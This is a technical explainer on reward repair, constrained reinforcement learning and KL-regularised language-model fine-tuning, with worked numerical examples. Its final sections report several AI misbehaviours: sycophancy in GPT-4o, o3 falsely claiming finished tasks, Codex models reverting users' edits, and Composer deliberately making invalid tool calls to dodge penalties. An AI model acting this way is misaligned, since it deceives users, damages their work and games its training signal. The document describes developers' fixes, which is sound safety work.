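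CyclER, which decides after each episode which steps to reward, doesn't fit the 1999 definition either. Shah and colleagues prove only that the resulting policy is approximately the most likely to satisfy the formula. But in their three test environments, agents trained with CyclER reached an accepting state an average of 2.0, 1.8 and 2.6 times per run, while agents trained on the unshaped combination of rewards never reached one.

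Reward machines cause similar confusion. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward machine is a way to represent rewards, not a shaping method. The guarantee about optimal policies comes from a particular way of deriving a potential from the machine's states.

A reader can tell which kind of addition a paper describes by comparing the addition's total along different trajectories. Jenner and colleagues prove that, with discounting and an infinite horizon, an addition is a bounded potential-based term exactly when its discounted total is the same for all trajectories that start in the same state. The bicycle's bonus fails this test because circling earns more of it than riding to the goal, and a penalty for violations fails because only some trajectories incur it.

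### The explanation in the 2018 paper

Ghosh and colleagues call reward shaping the closest related work to reward repair. They write that shaping provides "direct suggestions about the reward function", whereas repair enforces logical constraints.

This contrast is based on where a change comes from, which doesn't reliably separate shaping from repair. A shaping potential can come from a logical formula, as automaton-based potentials do, and a designer can repair a reward with a direct suggestion, such as subtracting 1.5 from the reward for the forbidden route. In the car study, the constraint determined how far to raise the weight on distance, but an engineer who guessed 0.39 would have produced the same repair. The contrast is right about purpose, since a repair succeeds only if the new policy passes a check against the rule, while shaping has no such rule to satisfy.

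Ghosh and colleagues mention in the same passage that shaping keeps the optimal policy unchanged, which is a better criterion. If the model is small enough to solve, a designer can apply this criterion to any change of reward by computing the optimal policies before and after. If they are the same, the change has not repaired anything. If the old policies broke the rule and the new ones follow it, the change is a repair, although perhaps not the smallest one. The bicycle's bonus changed the optimal policy without making it follow any rule, so it was neither shaping in the strict sense nor a repair.

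## How constrained reinforcement learning differs from reward repair

Reward repair makes the rule part of the reward, while constrained reinforcement learning leaves the reward unchanged and gives the agent a separate limit on violations. The two often lead to the same policy, and the most common constrained algorithms even work by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The policies can differ when the rule tolerates some violations. Some constrained methods also limit violations during training.

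### Constrained MDPs and the Lagrangian

A constrained MDP, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it, is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost function and a limit d, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected discounted total cost. If the model is finite and known, linear programming finds an optimal policy.

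The designer can limit the probability of a violation by using the product MDP and assigning a cost of 1 to the transition that first breaks the rule. Without discounting, the expected cost equals the violation probability. Discounting loosens the limit, just as it weakens a late penalty. With γ = 0.9, a limit of 0.05 permits a policy that breaks the rule at step 20 in 41% of runs.

Many algorithms combine the return and the constraint in one formula, the Lagrangian:

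L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises the ordinary reward minus λ times the cost. This is a reward repair with a penalty of λ for each violation. In reward repair the designer sets the penalty in advance, whereas a constrained algorithm raises it when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

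### When the best policy is a mixture

Suppose a risky policy earns a reward of 10 and breaks the rule with probability 0.2, while a safe policy earns 4 and never breaks it. The specification allows a violation probability of at most 0.05. An agent that follows the risky policy with probability q, and the safe policy otherwise, earns 4 + 6q on average and breaks the rule with probability 0.2q. The highest average reward within the limit is 5.5, at q = 0.25.

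| Penalty λ | Value of risky policy | Value of safe policy | Optimal choice | Highest value of the Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Risky | 10 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | Risky | 7 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | Any mixture | 5.5 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 | Safe | 6 |

The last column adds λd, here 0.05λ, to the value of the optimal choice. The sum is never lower than the best compliant policy's return, because the Lagrangian never subtracts anything from a compliant policy's return. Its minimum is 5.5, which equals the best compliant policy's return. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier proof that these two values also match in constrained MDPs generally.

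So the right penalty gives the designer the right value but does not guarantee the right policy. No fixed penalty makes the mixture the only optimum, as in Massiani and colleagues' example of an agent that can earn a reward by failing. At a penalty of 30 the two policies tie, and the purely risky one is also optimal, although it breaks the rule four times as often as the specification allows. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often needs a randomised policy. Ties like this one should therefore be common.

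If the specification allows no violations, only the safe policy complies, and any penalty above 30 makes it optimal. Reward repair and constrained reinforcement learning then produce the same policy.

A fixed penalty can also produce the mixture if the agent already randomises. An agent that follows the causal-entropy model takes the risk 25% of the time when the penalty is about 35.5, although this penalty again depends on the reward's scale.

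Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which an agent must spend, on long-run average, at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a hub. From the hub it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. Choosing between the two moves at random satisfies both requirements. Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 for each visit to the hub and a fixed weight for each visit to a region. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the hub. If one region's weight is the larger and exceeds 1, it stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal.

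Memory can replace randomness here. An agent also spends a third of its time in each place if it repeats this cycle: hub, first region, first region, hub, second region, second region. If the state records the position in this cycle, a designer can reward each correct move and make the cycle optimal. Fixed weights therefore fail with those particular rewards on the original state, but a reward repair that adds memory can solve the problem.

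### Multiplier methods

A multiplier method repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average return and cost.
2. Improve the policy for the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (average cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative.

Here η is a step size. The second step can use almost any learning algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian, for instance, uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large policy changes in a single update. Researchers apply multiplier methods to robots, power systems and, in constrained fine-tuning, language models.

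In the risky–safe example with η = 10, suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current penalty before each update of λ. While it takes the risk, its violation probability exceeds the limit by 0.15, so λ rises by 1.5 per update. Once λ passes 30, the agent plays safe. Its violation probability is then 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.5 per update. In the long run, the agent takes the risk for one update in four, which is the 25% mixture.

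However, the mixture exists only as an average over training. If the designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, the robot either always takes the risk or never does. With a limit of zero this problem disappears, because λ does not fall after it passes 30 and the method ends with an ordinary fixed penalty.

In practice, learners also react late to changes in the multiplier. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' two-region task, the multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 updates, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attribute violations during training to this kind of oscillation and overshoot. The standard update responds only to the accumulated excess cost. Their update, borrowed from control engineering, also responds to the current excess and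 to how fast the cost is rising. They report better results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

Later evidence for this remedy is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference in performance between it and the standard update, even after considerable tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, reports that the multiplier oscillates if it responds too strongly to the current cost and adapts slowly if it responds too weakly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes an update that should need less tuning. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which leaves the best policy unchanged but prevents a large λ from causing very large policy updates.

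### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update. It works as follows:

1. Collect trajectories with the current policy.
2. Use them to predict how small changes to the policy would affect its return and cost.
3. Find the change with the highest predicted return that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one in KL divergence.
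4. Shrink the change until estimates from the data confirm that it meets both conditions.
5. If no small change can meet the cost limit, take a step that only reduces the cost.

Since predictions can be wrong, the theory guarantees only that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the maximum KL divergence per update and ε_C is the largest expected difference in long-run cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so this guarantee would be empty. It also assumes an exact solution to step 3, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

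The case for CPO therefore rests mainly on experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit. A multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but sometimes exceeded it earlier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but substantially reduced the return. When the penalty was fixed, the results were very sensitive to its size. For a four-legged robot running in a circle, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

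### Keeping the multiplier or the budget in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the mixture problem by making the multiplier λ part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every value of λ. During deployment, it keeps updating λ from the costs it incurs and switches policies as λ changes. In the risky–safe example, a robot that repeats the task would take the risk in about one run out of four.

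They prove that the agent meets every constraint in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each batch of experience gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's average rewards. In a test where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. This method is unnecessary for a small known model, where the designer can compute the 25% mixture directly and have the robot randomise.

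A limit on average cost may still be the wrong specification. An average cost of 5 could mean that every run costs 5, or that one run in 20 costs 100 and the rest cost nothing. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) points out that a single multiplier responds only to the mean violation, so it gives the learner no information about which runs broke the rule or by how much.

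*Saute RL* addresses this by limiting the cost of each run. In the summary given by *PowerZooJax* (2026), the agent observes how much of its cost budget remains. It receives the ordinary reward while the budget lasts. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget.

This is reward repair in a product MDP whose memory is the remaining budget. A designer who allows a robot three steps in the forbidden zone per run could build the same thing with a counter. The resulting problem is stricter than the constrained MDP. In the risky–safe example, with a cost of 1 per violation and a budget of 0.05, any violation exceeds the budget, so the agent always plays safe and earns 4 instead of 5.5.

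Tests on Car Goal, where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, illustrate the effect on individual runs during training:

| Method | Task score | Average cost | Cost exceeded by 1% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68 |
| Multiplier method | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64 |
| Multiplier method with Stooke and colleagues' update | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 73 |
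| Budget in the state | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 |

The third method had a lower average cost than the standard multiplier method but higher costs in the worst cases. CPO did barely better than training without a constraint, unlike in Achiam and colleagues' tests.

An infinite penalty is hard for a learner to estimate, so later methods replace it with a finite one. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Jiang and colleagues that applies a penalty based on the run's whole accumulated cost when the agent exceeds its budget. The reward still changes abruptly at that step. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* instead uses changes in a potential that depends on the constraint record. Although this resembles reward shaping, the potential has no upper bound, so it can keep growing as violations accumulate and act as a penalty.

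Keeping accumulated cost in the state also allows other kinds of limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses this method to limit the probability of a high total cost, or the average cost of the worst runs.

### Holding a temporal-logic rule in every episode

In every training episode, including the first, the algorithm of Aksaray and colleagues is meant to have at least a chosen probability of satisfying a temporal-logic rule with a deadline. The agent isn't given the exact transition probabilities, but it is given which transitions are possible and which have a probability of at least 1 − ε.

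Suppose the robot is n steps from satisfying the rule and has k steps left. If it heads straight for the goal, each move succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, and a failed move sets it back by at most one step. It can therefore fail (k − n)/2 times, rounded down, and still satisfy the rule in time. With ε = 0.1 and n = 4, the probability of satisfying the rule is at least 66% with four steps left, 89% with six and 96% with eight. Before learning starts, the algorithm removes every action that could lead to a state where this bound is too low. If no actions remain in a state, the robot heads for the goal.

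In a simulated pickup-and-delivery task, the drone had to satisfy the rule with a probability of 0.7 and did so in 85.3% of 400,000 episodes. An ordinary learner rewarded only for satisfying the rule did so in 35.8%.

The proof of the guarantee has a gap. The bound assumes the robot will head for the goal for the rest of the episode, but the robot may later start exploring again. Suppose the required probability is 72%, and a robot in a corridor is four steps from its dock with six moves left, where the bound is 89%. The algorithm first sends it towards the dock. If two moves succeed, the robot is two steps away with four moves left, and it may now take a step back because its chance of docking would still be 72.9%. A robot that steps back whenever this is allowed docks on time in only 70.9% of episodes. The drone's rate of 85.3% shows that the bound can be conservative enough in practice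 to hide this problem.

*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by choosing one policy for the whole episode. With some probability the agent follows a policy designed to satisfy the rule, and otherwise it follows one that pursues reward. If the first policy satisfies the rule 90% of the time and the requirement is 70%, using it in 78% of episodes is enough even if the other policy never satisfies the rule. The agent estimates the success rate as it goes, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty. This is the risky–safe mixture again, and the agent has no protection in the episodes where it pursues reward.

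### Shielding

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that is too dangerous. Lin and colleagues describe an early version by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), which corrects actions that would break a linear temporal logic rule, and a later one by Jansen and colleagues (2020), which uses probabilities from a model checker.

The designer can build a shield from the same calculation that shows whether a repair is possible. For each action in the product MDP, a model checker computes the lowest violation probability the agent can still achieve after taking it. A strict shield allows only actions for which this probability is zero, so it intervenes before a violation becomes unavoidable.

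With an exact model, a strict shield and an infinite penalty lead to the same optimal policy. But a learner has to break the rule before it can learn from a penalty, while a shield protects it from the first step. In the corridor example, a strict shield leaves the robot with no acceptable action, as an infinite penalty does, so the designer has to set a tolerance. Even then, the shield doesn't recover the mixture. With a tolerance of 5%, it blocks the risky policy completely, and the agent earns 4.

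This protection depends on a model of what each action can lead to. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) notes that shields need such a model and a description of the safe states, but multiplier methods need neither. If the model omits a dangerous transition, the shield won't block it. The shield must also stay in place after training because the reward still favours the violation, whereas a designer can give a repaired reward to a different learner.

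### Comparisons of fixed penalties with constrained methods

The broadest recent comparison, with 2,480 training runs, is *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025). On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and compared the best one for each cost limit with two automatic updates, the standard one and that of Stooke and colleagues. The best fixed multiplier varied greatly between tasks, and which automatic update did better depended on the cost limit, even within one task. A designer who knows the right multiplier has little need for an automatic update, but finding it by trial can take dozens of training runs.

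Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, controlled heating and cooling in simulated buildings to minimize energy use and carbon emissions while keeping every room within a comfortable temperature range. They first used a planner that predicts the next temperature from a model. With this planner, a penalty gave the same results as a strict constraint once the penalty exceeded the constraint's shadow price, which is the rate at which the objective worsens as the constraint is tightened. In the risky–safe example the shadow price is 30, because eliminating a violation probability of 0.2 reduces the reward by 6.

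The shadow price differed between buildings. The penalty that did best on the 30 training scenarios scored 0.2% better than the strict constraint there but 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings. A penalty ten times as large matched the constraint on both sets. A lower penalty was better only when comfort counted for less in the score than it cost to provide. A designer who weighs comfort this way wants a trade-off, which a penalty expresses directly.

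Chen and colleagues then trained PPO in three ways: with the fixed penalty from the official score, with a multiplier, and with a projection that replaces each action with the nearest one that the model predicts will keep the room comfortable. The projection acts much like a shield. The table gives the total loss and, in brackets, the part due to discomfort, both in thousandths per step.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
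| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The projection kept rooms comfortable from the start, but its energy and carbon costs rose late in training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the learner may have received credit for the actions it proposed instead of the ones the system carried out. The multiplier method ended with the lowest loss. With the fixed penalty, the agent never learned to follow the rule, although the penalty was about four times the shadow price. A penalty large enough to make the optimal policy follow a rule can therefore still be too small for an agent to learn the rule in training.

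However, this experiment doesn't show that the penalty has to adapt. The multiplier rose to 50 in one long run and 61 in the other, so the adaptive method also penalised discomfort far more heavily. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed penalty of that size. The results beyond 400,000 steps come from only two runs per method.

Two smaller comparisons also favour penalties that adapt. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents had to collect data and then reach set locations. They finished in 18 steps on average with a multiplier, 106 with a large fixed penalty for failing, and 28 with no penalty for missing those locations. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.6 metres per second when the weights on reward and penalties adapted during training. It reached about 0.3 with either a fixed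 penalty or CRPO, a constrained method. The fixed penalty did keep the robot within its limits throughout learning.

Some methods enforce rules that must hold in every state by learning a separate multiplier for each one, which amounts to a reward repair whose penalty varies by state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this approach amplifies the oscillation of ordinary multiplier methods and proposes a way to stabilise it.

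### When to use each method

| Situation | Suitable method | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule allows no violations, and other learners will train on the same reward | Reward repair | A penalty above the threshold, and a check of the trained policy |
| The designer can state what a violation is worth | Fixed penalty of that size | A reliable value for a violation |
| The rule allows some violations, and the model is small and known | Constrained MDP solved by linear programming | Transition probabilities, and permission to randomise |
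| The rule limits the long-run average, and the model is unknown | Multiplier in the state | Continued updates of the multiplier after training |
| The limit is known but the right penalty isn't, and violations in training are tolerable | Multiplier method | A step size, and a check of the final policy |
| Average cost should stay near the limit during training | CPO | A starting policy that complies, or time to recover |
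| Every run has its own cost budget | Remaining budget in the state | A record of the cost so far |
| A rule with a deadline must hold with a set probability from the first episode | Switching between a compliant policy and a learning policy | Partial knowledge of the transitions |
| The agent must not break the rule even while learning | Shield | A model of which actions can lead to a violation |

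## The same repair in language-model training

To train language models to avoid certain answers, developers often optimise a formula with the same solution as the 2018 projection. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its score becomes the reward. Developers then fine-tune the original model, called the reference model, to increase its reward.

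### Fine-tuning as a projection

Maximising the reward alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy would write only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If π₀ is the reference model, π the trained model and r(x) the reward for answer x, the aim is to

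maximise E_π[r(x)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β is the price of each unit of divergence. The rearrangement that gave the 2018 projection also shows that the best π is

π*(x) = (1/Z) × π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

This is the projection with π₀ in place of P and −r(x)/β in place of the penalty c. Ghosh and colleagues had to assume that trajectory probabilities follow from returns, but that assumption is unnecessary here because a developer can compute π₀(x) from the reference model.

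The size of a penalty matters only relative to β. Suppose the reference model breaks a rule in 10% of its answers, and the only reward is −1 for a violation. The optimal policy still breaks the rule in 3.9% of its answers when β = 1, but in only 0.07% when β = 0.2.

If violations have a reward of minus infinity and all other answers have a reward of zero, the optimum is the reference model conditioned on compliance. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Answers with curses get zero probability, and the others keep their relative probabilities. (The paper's formula has the labels for cursing and clean answers the wrong way round, but the explanation after it is correct.)

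Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already reached this result by setting targets for the model's output as a whole. A designer can require, for example, that every text is about sports and that half mention a female character. As in Ganchev and colleagues' method, the designer sets the targets and an algorithm finds the weights. When every requirement must hold for every text, the solution is again the conditioned model.

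A reward of minus infinity defines the target but can't be used for training. Standard language models give every token some probability, so all of them would have an expected reward of minus infinity, and the reward couldn't rank them. Even with finite rewards, the formula describes only the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, at the same divergence from the reference model, adding an explicit KL penalty increased the measured reward but not the true reward.

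### Two obstacles that tools can bring back

The rule about washing before entering the lab needed a product MDP because the robot's location didn't show whether it had washed. When a language model writes a single answer, its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. A rule such as "do not name the patient after promising anonymity" therefore needs no added memory.

Random transitions aren't a problem either, because appending a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. All the randomness after the prompt comes from the model's choices, so every distribution over answers has a policy that produces it. Conditioning therefore can't make the model rely on a lucky environment, which is what happened in the crash example.

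Both obstacles can arise again when a model uses tools. A coding agent's transcript may not show that somebody has edited a file since the agent last read it, or the software may have cut old messages from it to save space. Commands can also have unpredictable results. Training only on the runs in which a clean-up command did no damage would repeat the mistake in the crash example.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the formula for whole agent trajectories. The proof's last step sets the trained model's distribution equal to the target. This may be impossible when tool outputs are random, because the target can require favorable outputs to be more likely than they are.

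### The cost of conditioning

The simplest way to sample from the conditioned model is rejection sampling, which draws answers from the reference model until one complies. It needs no training, and its samples follow the conditioned model's distribution exactly. If a share p of the reference model's answers comply, it takes 1/p draws on average, and the KL divergence of the conditioned model from the reference model is ln(1/p).

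| Reference answers that comply | KL cost | Average draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.105 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 100 |

Conditioning therefore takes few samples when the model already complies most of the time. Rejection sampling also works only if the developer can discard a bad answer before it has any effect. A draft reply is easy to discard, but sampling again can't restore a file that an agent has deleted.

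### Why training alone falls short

Training a model to produce the conditioned distribution directly, so as to avoid the repeated draws, usually fails. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) show in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning on compliant texts makes violations rarer but never gives them a probability of exactly zero.

Blocking forbidden tokens as they come up prevents violations but gives the wrong distribution. Kim and colleagues consider a ban on the word "malaria". A model conditioned on never using the word would begin fewer sentences about mosquitoes spreading disease, because such sentences tend to lead to "malaria". A model with the token blocked begins them as often as before and then has to finish them another way.

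The earlier formula for a conditioned policy gives the right distribution, but using it requires knowing, for each possible next token, the probability that the finished text will comply. Computing this probability means summing over all possible continuations. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient token-by-token model can match the conditioned distribution in every case, even when the reference model and the rule can both be computed efficiently.

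Their proof uses a model that writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. The conditioned model would give positive probability only to puzzles that have a solution. An efficient version could therefore be used to determine quickly whether any given puzzle is solvable, which is NP-hard. Other rules are easy to condition on. If the text must start with a certain phrase, for example, the model can continue from that phrase.

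Kim and colleagues' own method, GUARD, combines training with rejection sampling. It trains a model a′ to approximate the conditioned distribution g, then draws from a′ until an answer complies. If g′ is the distribution of the accepted answers, then

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) + ln(1/acceptance rate of a′)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training a′ to be close to g limits both the distortion and the number of draws.

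Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two rules that the reference models rarely satisfied. When a 30-token text had to contain the string "amazing", the acceptance rate rose from 0.23% to 41.6%, which reduces the average number of draws needed for an accepted text from 435 to 2.4. When a story with an unhappy opening had to end very positively, the rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. Asking for the required feature in the prompt also raised acceptance, but the texts became less varied, and "amazing" tended to appear near the start. Measuring only compliance would miss this loss of variety. Neither rule concerns safety, which Kim and colleagues suggest as a possible application.

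### When the checker makes mistakes

GUARD guarantees that every answer passes the checker, but a checker for a rule about natural language can be wrong. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers break the rule, and the checker misses a fifth of those but never rejects a compliant answer. Out of 100 answers, 90 compliant ones and 2 violations pass. Conditioning perfectly on the checker's verdict therefore leaves violations in 2/92, or 2.2%, of the answers. A larger penalty can't reduce this rate, because the missed violations receive no penalty.

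The same checker is almost useless when compliance is rare. If only 1% of answers comply, out of 1,000 answers 10 comply and 198 violations pass, so 95% of the accepted answers break the rule. Optimising for another reward can make this worse, because it favours any missed violations that score highly.

The miss rate can be hard to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that human reviewers and an automated grader agreed 75% of the time on whether claims were factually correct. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans, so human judgement wasn't a reliable standard either.

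### Early ways to put rules into the reward

*Safe RLHF* (2023) treats training as a constrained MDP. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF collects separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, and sets a limit on the cost. The 2025 paper notes that the method gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet that limit.

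Later work offers different kinds of guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that its two algorithms converge to the best solution without training a separate reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to keep every policy used during training within the limits with high probability, including the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries in order to collect feedback.

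*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from written rules. For a request that the model should refuse, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. It deducts a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and gives 1 point to any answer with disallowed content. The method uses true-or-false statements about each answer, such as "contains judgemental language", as features, and fits a safety reward to the rankings that the rules imply. Developers combine this with a reward model trained only for helpfulness. Like Ghosh and colleagues' repair of the car's reward, the method adjusts a reward built from features, but the developers can choose features that match the rule, and they don't look for the smallest change.

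### Developers' accounts of changed rewards

Developers have since described several cases of changing a reward after a model misbehaved. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update. When training GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward.

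The GPT-5 system card also describes a reward for honesty about failure. An earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model impossible coding tasks, broken tools and questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do what the user asked.

A third change concerned Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% and then 88% over successive models.

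| Measure (lower is better) | Earlier model | Model trained with the new reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy score | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Deceptive answers, impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Failure to avoid destructive actions | 24% | 12% |

These are large improvements, but each row compares two different models, so the effect of the reward change alone remains unknown. In the Codex case, OpenAI also added instructions to the prompt. Measuring that effect would require training the same model with and without the reward change.

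The deception tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a separate set of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The sycophancy result has better support from early tests with real users, where sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, although this too was a comparison with GPT-4o.

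In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two repairs to the reward for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Their training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. They fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

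Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less often and changed the reward to stabilise its behaviour. They report that edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code after a round of training on real interactions, but that figure covers the whole training method, and they give no before-and-after figures for either repair.

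Changing a reward may not remove a habit that has already spread to later training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent mentions of goblins by the company's models to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Developers applied the reward only when the personality was switched on, but the habit also appeared when the personality was off, and answers with goblins in them entered the data used to train later models.

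OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and retired the personality, so no figure isolates the effect of removing the reward. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.
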